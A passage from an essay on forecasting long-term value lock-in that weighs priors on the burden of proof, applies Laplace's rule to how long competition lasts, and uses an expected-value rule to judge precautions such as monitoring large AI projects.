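That is three times the chance of the takeover alone. But the routes probably share obstacles, just as the arguments shared an assumption. For example, if keeping AI systems loyal for millions of years is impossible, a takeover and an enforced treaty are both less likely to produce lasting values. A forecaster should first estimate the chance that such an obstacle exists, then consider the routes that remain.

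### Who has the burden of proof

MacAskill puts the burden of proof on people who say that we live at a decisive time, because the claim is so specific. Ord objects that a prior like MacAskill's would give extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century almost no chance before anyone had looked at nuclear weapons or AI, and he finds that confidence suspicious.

Both complaints are reasonable, since MacAskill's prior assigns a low probability to the claim that the decisive century is *this* one. It leaves open whether there will be a decisive century at all, so it doesn't support a forecast that competition will continue forever.

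The claim that competition will continue for another million years needs a prior as well. If something has lasted *n* periods, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of lasting *m* more of

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

States have competed for roughly 50 centuries. The chance that competition lasts another 10,000 centuries is then 51/10,051, or about 0.5%, and reaching even odds takes a Bayes factor of 196. If we instead count rivalry between human groups over the 2,000 centuries of our species, the chance is 17% and the factor needed is 5. This calculation depends on the starting date as much as Ord's does, but with either date, another million years of competition starts out less likely than not.

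Historical examples of rivals catching up can't supply much of the missing evidence, because the prior already includes the fact that competition has survived until now. Better evidence would show that something could keep the risk of a takeover extremely low, for example that distant colonies could always defend themselves. The forecaster should also count the steps that continued competition requires, since it has to survive every possible takeover, agreement and catastrophe.

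Evidence against endless competition raises the combined probability of all other futures, but it does not necessarily favour an equally long-lived singleton. Periods of competition and unified rule could alternate, as they did in China, or humanity could become extinct. Anyone who gives most of the probability to a single outcome for the next million years bears the burden of proof.

### Acting on a claim without believing it

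A forecaster can think lock-in this century is improbable and still want to guard against it, as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. In 2019, MacAskill put the probability that we live at the most influential time between 0.1% and 1%, though he called these numbers very made-up and unstable. He still thought that 0.1% might justify spending significant resources as if the claim were true, just as 30% would.

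A simple rule shows why. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, and *r* the fraction of the risk that a precaution would remove. The precaution is worth its cost, *C*, if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a bad lock-in would do as much harm as losing 1,000 years of world output, and a precaution would remove 1% of the risk. If *p*, the probability of a bad lock-in, is 0.1%, the precaution is worth up to 1% of one year's output, or about $1 trillion. If *p* is 1 in 100 million, it is worth about $10 million.

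The choice of prior therefore affects how much to spend even when everyone still doubts the claim. The rule also becomes less trustworthy as the numbers get more extreme, because with a large enough *L* it can justify almost any expense at almost any probability. MacAskill lists tiny chances of enormous value among the problems that philosophers have not solved.

Someone who wants to reduce the risk also has to compare acting now with acting later. At a real return of 5% a year, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, which is MacAskill's main reason to take waiting seriously. But the savings would be useless against a lock-in that had already happened, and a hostile ruler could confiscate them.

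Precautions can cause harm too, so the more harm one could do, the higher the probability of lock-in needed to justify it. A 1% chance of lock-in could easily justify monitoring the largest AI projects or requiring several people to approve any change to a military AI's goals. It is a much weaker reason to create a world authority with the power to stop every rival, given Hanson's warning that such an authority could impose its own values permanently.
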